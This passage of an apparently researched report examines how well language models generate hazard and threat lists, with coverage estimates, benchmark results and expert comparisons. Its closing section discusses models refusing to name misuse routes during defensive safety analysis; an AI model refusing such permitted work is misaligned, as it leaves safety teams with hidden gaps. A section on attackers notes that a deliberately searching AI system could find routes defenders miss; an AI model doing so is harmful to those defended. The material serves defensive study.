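Avestimehr and colleagues make the same distinction mathematically. Good–Turing estimates what is still unseen from the current generator, including invalid answers, rather than how many valid discoveries remain.

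### Estimating what two lists have missed

Ecologists often estimate a population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and then catching a second sample. If a quarter of the second sample have tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that researchers with two lists of named cases don't need tags, because merging the lists shows which cases are on both. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ items and share m of them, then

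estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Two hazard lists with ten relevant hazards each and five in common give an estimate of 10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20.

The method assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Suppose instead that two models omit the same eight of the hospital's 20 hazards. Their lists of ten must then come from the other 12, so they share at least eight entries. If they share exactly eight, the method estimates a total of 12.5 hazards. The merged list contains 12, so it appears to be 96% complete, but its real coverage is 60%. Sharing more omissions makes the merged list look more complete.

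The estimate is also too low when both lists merely favour the same hazards. Two separate runs of 60 answers from the uneven pool would each contain about 12 different hazards, with nearly ten in common, which gives an estimated total of about 16.

Epidemiologists have this problem with overlapping medical records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it to other registers. This makes a case in the hospital database more likely to appear in the other registers, so the estimated number of cases is too low. Models trained on the same text, or on each other's answers, may be related in a similar way.

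*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that researchers cannot test whether two lists are independent if those are the only lists they have. The French review recommends at least three. A third model may not help much with hazards, because it could miss the same ones. A list written by hospital staff would be a better check, since staff forget things for different reasons. They would have to write it before seeing the model's list. If they read that list first and add only what it lacks, the overlap will be close to zero and the estimated total far too high. The estimate will also be too high if two wordings of the same hazard are not matched.

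### Weighting hazards by severity

So far, each hazard has counted equally. To give more weight to serious ones, let wₕ be the expected harm from hazard h (its probability times its severity). Then

weighted coverage = Σₕ wₕ × [1 − (1 − pₕ)ⁿ] ÷ Σₕ wₕ

If the five obscure hazards each have ten times the weight of the other hazards, weighted coverage is 27% after 60 answers, although the team has found 62% of the hazards. It rises to 77% after 600 answers. If the five well-known hazards have the larger weights instead, weighted coverage is 88% after 60 answers.

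Repetition is therefore much more dangerous if models seldom name the most serious hazards. None of these studies tested how often they do. People write at length about disasters, so models may readily name the causes of past ones. But some hazards that have not yet caused a disaster could be just as severe, and models may miss them because they have not prompted investigations or news reports.

The weights are also hard to set. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns that severity scores don't measure risk without further assumptions about probabilities, consequences and overlap. If a list includes both "the assistant copies a wrong dose" and "the pharmacist misses the wrong dose", adding their weights may count the same injured patient twice.

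### The cost of reading more answers

Generating thousands of answers takes little effort, but somebody has to read them. Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each answer from the uneven pool.

| Answers read | Reviewing time | New hazards | Time per new hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 | 2 hours | 12.4 | 10 minutes |
| Next 540 | 18 hours | 6.1 | 3 hours |
| Next 5,400 | 180 hours | 1.5 | 120 hours |

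The last 180 hours might be worthwhile if the remaining hazards could kill someone, but interviews with staff would probably find them faster.

A reviewer's mistakes matter more as new hazards become rarer. Among the middle 540 answers, only about 1% name a new hazard. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* works through almost the same case. If 1% of proposals are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the others, only 48% of the accepted proposals are correct. With those error rates, the hospital reviewer would add about one false entry, such as a reworded repeat, for every real hazard. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a contamination trap. An error rate that did little damage early on can let in more invalid items than valid ones once the easy discoveries run out.

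Real reviewers may do worse than that. When Si and colleagues split their expert reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time on which research ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter, compared with 50% by chance. The best automated judge agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time. Deciding whether a hazard is relevant may be easier than judging a research idea, but these results are a reason not to let a model do all the filtering.

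Bay and Yearick show why keeping only the hazards that several answers mention works badly when the right answer is uncommon. A vote among many answers settles on the model's most common one, and further sampling strengthens the majority even if it is wrong. In the hospital example, dropping hazards that appear only once would remove four of the 12 the team found, and the team had collected more answers to find hazards like these.

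### Whether attackers would have the same ideas

A narrow list may protect better than its coverage implies. If attackers ask similar models for ideas, they will mostly get the same common answers as the defenders. A later AI system that came up with harmful plans itself might also produce those answers. No study cited here compared attackers' choices with a defender's list, so what follows is reasoning supported only by evidence about other kinds of ideas.

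In the uneven pool, the hazards still missing after 60 answers have a combined chance of about 7% of coming up in the next answer. If every hazard in the pool were a misuse route and an attacker asked the same model once, the suggested route would be on the defenders' list about 93% of the time, even though the list covers only 62% of the routes. For this kind of attacker, the Good–Turing estimate is close to what the defenders need to know, which is the chance that the model suggests a route missing from their list.

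Different models favour some of the same ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), Claude and Gemini each produced 300 combinations of three building blocks for AI research. The most common building block for both was sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying the inside of a model, which appeared in 43% of Claude's combinations and 26% of Gemini's. Rewording the request may not help an attacker much either, since different models' solutions remained so similar in *IDEAFix*.

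But an attacker can ask more than once and choose a suggestion that the defenders seem not to have expected. With 20 independent suggestions from the same pool, there is about a 76% chance that at least one is missing from the defenders' list. The defenders have to prepare for every serious route because the attacker needs only one that works.

A more capable system could also search beyond the common answers. *The Alien Space of Science* describes a program that looks for coherent research directions scientists would be unlikely to think of. The program's most common building block appeared in fewer than 7% of its combinations, so a system designed to avoid the usual choices can do so, at least when it picks from a fixed set of building blocks.

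People may also produce a wider range of ideas than models do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) finds that models' ideas fall within a substantially narrower part of its classification than human researchers' ideas do. Attackers also differ from defenders in what they know, what they want and how much failure they can tolerate. A model may refuse to describe some misuse routes to a safety team, even though an attacker could get them from a model without those restrictions.

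The argument is most convincing for casual attackers who take a model's first suggestion. It gives little reassurance about a determined attacker or a system that searches deliberately, and it doesn't apply to accidents. A night pharmacist who skips a second check isn't following a model's suggestion, so that hazard is just as likely to cause harm even if models rarely mention it.

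## What tests of AI-generated hazard and threat lists have found

A model's own answers don't show which hazards it never lists. To find those omissions, researchers need to test the model on a system whose hazards they already know, at least in part. The best case is an application whose developers put the flaws in on purpose. More often, researchers compare a model's list with one that experts wrote. Other studies have no hazard list, but measure how much models' judgments overlap with each other's and with people's.

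### Applications with deliberate flaws

Programmers build some applications with deliberate flaws so that security testers can practise on them. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two such applications to score threat lists. AzureGoat is a set of cloud services with 7 known vulnerabilities. The Vulnerable Bank Application, or VulnBank, has 63, including 10 in its AI customer-support assistant.

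The researchers compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, with the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool. ThreMoLIA gives GPT-5 a description of the system and published catalogues of threats. The Microsoft tool uses no language model and derives threats from a diagram by fixed rules. These rules follow STRIDE, a common set of six threat categories: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one took an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

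Neither tool received the list of known vulnerabilities. An expert later counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that would let someone exploit it. The score is the share of known vulnerabilities that were covered.

| Threat list for VulnBank | Vulnerabilities covered, of 63 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tool | 35 | 56% |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 | 73% |
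| ThreMoLIA, with project documents | 54 | 86% |
| ThreMoLIA, with further documents | 52 | 83% |
| The two ThreMoLIA lists with documents, merged | 58 | 92% |

On AzureGoat, ThreMoLIA covered all 7 vulnerabilities and the Microsoft tool covered 4.

Part of the gap on VulnBank comes from its AI assistant, which has 10 vulnerabilities. The Microsoft tool missed all 10, while the best ThreMoLIA lists covered them all. The merged ThreMoLIA list also did better on the other 53 vulnerabilities, covering 48 where the Microsoft tool covered 35. Project documents improved coverage, much as the content of the system description mattered for Meta-STPA. The second batch of documents brought no further gain by itself, though a difference of two vulnerabilities could easily be chance.

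These figures also allow a check on capture–recapture, the method that estimates a total from the overlap between two lists. Adamov and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it needs only their scores. The two lists with documents covered 54 and 52 vulnerabilities, and 58 between them, so they had 54 + 52 − 58 = 48 in common. The estimated total is then

54 × 52 ÷ 48 = 58.5

The merged list contained 58 of the 63 vulnerabilities, but a team without the answer key would have concluded that it was practically complete. If the two lists had missed vulnerabilities independently, only one or two would have been missing from both (9 × 11 ÷ 63 ≈ 1.6), rather than five. Shared omissions are to be expected, because the same model wrote both lists and the second set of documents included the first. This is one application and the numbers are small, but the error is in the direction that theory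 predicts, and it concerns actual threats.

### How far the high scores carry

The 92% coverage is the best evidence available here that a language model can produce a broad threat list, but there are several reasons not to expect the same figure elsewhere.

The researchers were testing their own tool, and matching threats to vulnerabilities takes judgment. They also did not count false alarms. They argue that a system has no fixed number of valid threats, so an entry that matches no known vulnerability needn't be wrong. That is reasonable, but a tool could then raise its score just by writing more, so somebody who has to read the list would want to know its length as well as its coverage. ThreMoLIA has an automatic check, also run by a language model, that removes invented entries, but Adamov and colleagues leave the details to a later paper.

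Each ThreMoLIA score combines three runs, so a team that runs the tool once will probably find fewer threats. GPT-5 may also have seen public descriptions of both applications in training. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but the model might still have recognised their designs.

Most importantly, the vulnerabilities in practice applications belong to well-known classes, because the applications exist to teach those classes. ThreMoLIA's catalogues, one of which covers the ten main risks for applications built on language models, list many of the same classes. The test therefore shows that the tool can recognise where familiar kinds of flaw may occur in a system that is new to it, which is most of what an ordinary security review has to do. The test provides little evidence that the tool can find hazards that no catalogue contains, or accidents such as a night pharmacist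 skipping a second check.

A practice application can contain flaws that its developers never intended. The answer key omits these, so a tool gets no credit for finding them.

### Lists that experts wrote

Most systems have no reference list of hazards or threats, so researchers usually ask people to write one. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, tested six tools that use language models to list threats. The tools produced 56 threat lists for two applications that involve biometric authentication, such as identifying a user by a physical feature. The researchers compared these lists with four baselines representing the work of novices and experts.

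The tools' threats somewhat resembled those that people had listed, but the tools performed poorly overall and were particularly weak at finding expert-level threats. If that holds generally, a tool will mostly suggest threats that a junior analyst would have thought of anyway. Prompting and the underlying model's reasoning ability contributed about equally to the differences between the tools, so a team that can't get a better model may still improve its list by changing its prompts.

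These results look much worse than ThreMoLIA's, but the two studies measured different things. Experts may list threats that depend on how people will use a particular biometric system, which a catalogue of common software flaws would not include. The models and prompts also differed. The matching method could account for some of the gap too. Mollaeefar and colleagues automated the matching with embedding similarity, which made it possible to compare 56 lists, whereas an expert did it by hand for ThreMoLIA. Similarity scores do not reliably distinguish separate threats from rewordings, so they could have made coverage look too high or too low.

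*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (2025) used a larger reference set of 745 known threats across 24 system descriptions, or about 31 per system. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet listed threats in the STRIDE categories, either as a single agent or as two agents working together. Their lists lacked the depth and reliability of expert-written ones, but included plausible threats that were missing from the reference lists.

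A score against a reference list gives no credit for those extra threats. Suppose a system has 40 real threats, and the experts list 31 of them. A model lists 20 of the experts' threats and 5 real ones that the experts missed. It scores 20 ÷ 31, or 65%, with or without the 5 extra threats. For a team that already has the experts' list, those 5 are the only useful part of the model's output, because they raise the team's coverage from 31 to 36 of the 40 threats. Another model could score higher and add nothing to the experts' list. A team that plans to use a model alongside its experts should therefore read the entries that match no reference threat before dismissing them as errors.

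### Simulated groups and shared mistakes

People often list privacy threats in a group session, where colleagues from different departments discuss a design. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) evaluated PILLAR GO, a tool that simulates such a session with several language-model agents. The tool follows LINDDUN, a method that sorts privacy threats into seven categories, one of which covers whether someone could link two records to the same person. The simulated groups could produce more accurate and more comprehensive lists than a single agent. Models running on the team's own computers could match those running in the cloud, which is useful for a hospital that doesn't want to send its system designs to another company.

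This result is consistent with the experiment in which simulated writers produced a much narrower pool than real ones, because that experiment compared simulated people with real people, while Bissoli and colleagues compared several agents with one. A simulated group can outperform a single agent and still fall well short of a real meeting. Some of the group's advantage may come from extra attempts. Five agents that each propose threats sample the model at least five times, so a fair test of the group format would give the single agent as many attempts.

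Agents can't correct a mistake that all of them make. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, used four ways of prompting to have five models from different companies assign six known threats to 5G phone networks to STRIDE categories. Nearly every answer put eavesdropping on one internal connection under information disclosure only, although according to the telecom standards it can also lead to spoofing and tampering. For a threat in which a device sends false information about the part of the network it wants to use, only Google's Gemini consistently gave the standard's category, and most of the others chose spoofing.

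Six threats are too few to estimate a general error rate, and AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that other classifications may be defensible. The models also had to sort threats, which is easier than thinking of them. But an error like the eavesdropping one could shorten a hazard list, because a list that stops at "someone reads the data" omits what that person could do next. Asking a model from another company would not have corrected the error.

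### The first tests with ChatGPT

Researchers began testing hazard analysis with ChatGPT in 2023, using models far weaker than today's. The error rates they found are out of date, but their experiments are still relevant to how to divide the work between people and models.

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) studied three versions of a water heater. The simplest had a tank, a heater, a thermometer and a controller. The second added valves, and the third added a heat exchanger. For every control action, they wrote questions using the standard phrases of STPA, such as whether switching the heater on too early could make the outgoing water hotter than 90 degrees. ChatGPT answered 78 such questions.

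Of the 78 answers, 50 contained something both correct and useful, and 46 contained an error. The results got worse as the heater became more complicated. Useful material appeared in 5 of 6 answers about the simplest version, 20 of 28 about the middle one and 25 of 44 about the most complex. Errors appeared in 3, 14 and 29 answers respectively.

These numbers measure accuracy, not coverage, because people had already chosen the questions. In preliminary trials, ChatGPT's answers had included other dangers, such as water freezing in the tank. The researchers wanted answers about only one hazard, so they added a sentence to the description stating that there were no more dangerous events. A team that copies a prompt written for a narrow question could suppress suggestions in the same way without noticing.

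Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's output with experts' published analyses of two systems, automatic emergency braking in cars and a system for managing electricity demand. They tested three methods: a single request, repeated requests, and a repeated exchange in which experts also corrected the model. ChatGPT alone was not reliable enough, but with more exchange, experts and ChatGPT together could do better than experts alone.

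Prompts written specifically for STPA made the answers more relevant, but the results tended to be more conservative and less comprehensive. A team could avoid choosing between relevance and coverage by using a general prompt to collect candidates and an STPA-specific one to describe those worth keeping.

Qi and colleagues also sort risks by who knows about them. Some risks appear in standards and academic papers but are forgotten by the analyst, and a model trained on that literature can supply them. Others are too new or too specific to one application to appear in the general literature, so only people who study that system can find them. Later results fit this division well. ThreMoLIA did best on catalogued flaws, and the tools in the biometric benchmark did worst on threats that required expertise to identify.

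### Simulated experts agree more than real ones

After listing hazards, a team has to estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and it may want to use models for that as well.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would help criminals in one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller businesses. The experts gave estimates, discussed them in an online workshop and then gave final ones. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the same estimates, using five expert personas to get a wider range of opinions.

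The five personas' estimates varied less than the nine people's, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply through the model, the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

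The personas may have been right to agree more closely, a possibility Murray and colleagues leave open. The true values are unknown, and the nine people were not a random sample, since the researchers had approached 43. But agreement among five personas that share one model is weak evidence. The low estimates matter for hazard lists because teams prune their lists by probability and severity. If a model's estimates are systematically too low, a team can drop a hazard that someone had already identified.

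### Criticising research papers

Two recent studies compared people and models as reviewers of scientific papers. Reviewers look for what is wrong with a paper, which resembles asking what could go wrong with a system.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used 24 papers about whether a virus similar to one found in mice causes breast cancer. Three experts and four models (two each from Google and OpenAI) answered a long questionnaire about each paper. For 75 of the written answers, GPT-5 scored from 0 to 4 how much each pair of answers overlapped.

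A model's answer overlapped with an expert's about as much as two experts' answers did with each other, but two models' answers overlapped much more. Experts differed most on two questions about method, one of which asked for the study's limitations. On these questions they seldom contradicted one another, but each noticed something different, so their combined answers were much fuller than any single one.

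The researchers then scored each model against the three experts' combined answer. Most scores were 2 or higher out of 4, so a model typically captured much of what the experts had found together. Each model raised 51 to 62 points that the paper supported and no expert had mentioned, but omitted 64 to 68 points that experts had made. On the questions about method, the models tended to omit the same information, such as whether the sample was large enough or which country the study came from. On limitations, they commented less often than the experts on possible errors or missing information in the papers.

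Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to testing diversity and coverage together, because the researchers measured both on the same answers. One model gave a broad answer, and additional models mostly repeated it, including its gaps. Three experts gave narrower answers with different gaps. A model might therefore be the better choice for a team that can consult only one source, but a team that can consult four would probably do better to include some people.

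The comparison has some weaknesses. The overlap result combines eight questions, most of which asked for evidence or explanations rather than limitations. GPT-5 also acted as the judge, although the researchers checked a sample of its scores. Some of the points counted as omissions by the models were irrelevant remarks by experts.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared human reviews of 600 machine-learning papers with reviews from five automated systems. Nobody knows how many flaws a paper has, so the researchers merged the flaws that people and systems had found, after a language model removed those it judged invalid. People found 31% of the critical flaws in this merged set. The system Reviewer2 found 64%, another found 35%, and the other three found between 20% and 25%.

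Reviewer2 was far more thorough than the human reviewers, who often work under time pressure, but it missed about a third of the critical flaws in the merged set. Coverage is measured against that set, so the set itself has 100% coverage by definition. That figure doesn't measure how well a person and a model would do working together. The merged set also leaves out any flaw that everyone missed, and it may lack some good human criticisms that the judging model rejected because they were unusual.

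The automated systems were weakest at telling good papers from bad ones. People found significantly more critical flaws in papers that conferences later rejected than in those they accepted, while the automated systems found about as many in both. Similarly, in hazard analysis, a model that produces a reasonable list of concerns for any system may do little to show which systems are dangerous.

### What people's own lists leave out

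Specialists studying one system wrote the human lists in these comparisons. Published lists of AI risks better represent what organisations normally rely on, and they have large gaps.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted them into 24 types. The frameworks covered 8 of the 24 types on average, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% included risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and only two frameworks (3%) included questions about the welfare of AI systems. Of the classified risks, 62% concerned what happens after an AI system goes into use, and 13% concerned what happens before.

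Some of these gaps are deliberate, since a framework about language models doesn't need to cover every type of risk. But if a company combined three of the 74 frameworks at random, there would be about an 80% chance that none of them covered interacting AI systems. The 24 types come mostly from these frameworks, so the repository can't be used to find a type of risk that all 74 omit.

A model's list should be judged by the same standard as the published frameworks. A list that covered 8 of the 24 types would be as broad as the average framework, but every company might get the same 8. Together, the 74 frameworks cover all 24 types because they leave out different ones.

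People don't always write their own lists, however. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined about 460,000 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their AI models, from the website Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section about risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Most developers had left the standard template unfilled. Removing the duplicates left 2,672 cards with original text about risks. The repetition came mostly from copying, and few experiments with language models have produced a pool as repetitive.

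Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' risks with those in an earlier version of the AI Risk Repository and with the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of actual harm. The table shows how the entries in each source divide among five of the seven categories the researchers used.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
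| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | about 1% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Discrimination and technical failures made up 81% of the developers' risks and 51% of the incidents. Applied to all seven categories, the formula for the effective number of ideas gives the equivalent of about 3.6 equally common categories for the developers' risks and 5.5 for the incidents. The comparison counts repeated mentions, so the developers' figure would be different without the copying.

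The incident figures are also incomplete. Journalists are more likely to report a fraud than a gradual loss of skills at work, so slow harms may be more common than the database suggests. Rao and colleagues therefore regard the researchers' interest in social and economic harm as forward-looking. They are more critical of how both groups of experts covered malicious use, because the experts named less of it than the database contains. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents.

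### Misuse routes and refusals

If people under-report malicious use, a model could be most helpful in identifying it. But developers train models to refuse some requests about causing harm, which could instead make this the area where a model helps least.

Rao and colleagues describe several tools that help developers anticipate harm. FarSight shows developers news about related incidents while they work, and AHA! uses short scenarios to prompt a language model or online workers to describe possible harms. RiskRAG retrieves material from other model cards and from the AI Incident Database. These two sources would probably produce different lists of risks, since malicious use accounts for 4% of the risks in model cards and 22% of those in incidents. Retrieving real incidents looks like a simple way to add misuse routes to a list, though it can only suggest routes that someone has already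 tried.

A model's refusals can keep a whole category of misuse off the list, however often the team asks. If 6 of the hospital assistant's 20 hazards are misuse routes and the model refuses to discuss half of them, coverage can't exceed 85% with that prompt. Models from other companies may leave out the same hazards if their developers have banned the same subjects.

The VulnBank test gives some idea of how serious a problem refusals are in ordinary security work. STRIDE threats mostly describe what an attacker might do, so a cautious model could decline to list them. Adamov and colleagues don't report any refusals, but the merged list missed five vulnerabilities, so refusals can explain at most five omissions. Refusals may have been more common in single runs, since another run could have included the threats that one run left out. GPT-5 was also working from a system diagram for an obviously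 defensive purpose, so the result may not carry over to more sensitive subjects, such as biological weapons, or to models with stricter rules.

A model's open refusal does limited harm because the team can see it and ask a person instead. An omitted category, or a vague warning about "bad actors" in its place, is harder to notice. Rao and colleagues found the same vagueness in people's work. One developer's entire entry for a video-generating model was "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to fraud, political deception or nothing harmful.

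The hospital team can check for misuses that the model leaves out without saying so by writing its own short list of categories before asking the model, such as fraud, theft of records, impersonation of staff and sabotage. The team can then ask about each category separately and note whether the model gives a usable entry, a vague one or a refusal. A model is most likely to withhold instructions for carrying out the misuse, but the team seldom needs them. An entry such as "An employee uses the assistant to produce false medical records" is specific enough to start planning a precaution.

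Researchers could measure the effect of refusals more directly by comparing two versions of one model, one with refusal training and one without. Each version would list hazards for systems from the AI Incident Database, described as they were before the harm occurred. If both versions named the accidents equally often but the version with refusal training missed more of the deliberate harms, the difference would show how much refusals had reduced coverage of those harms.
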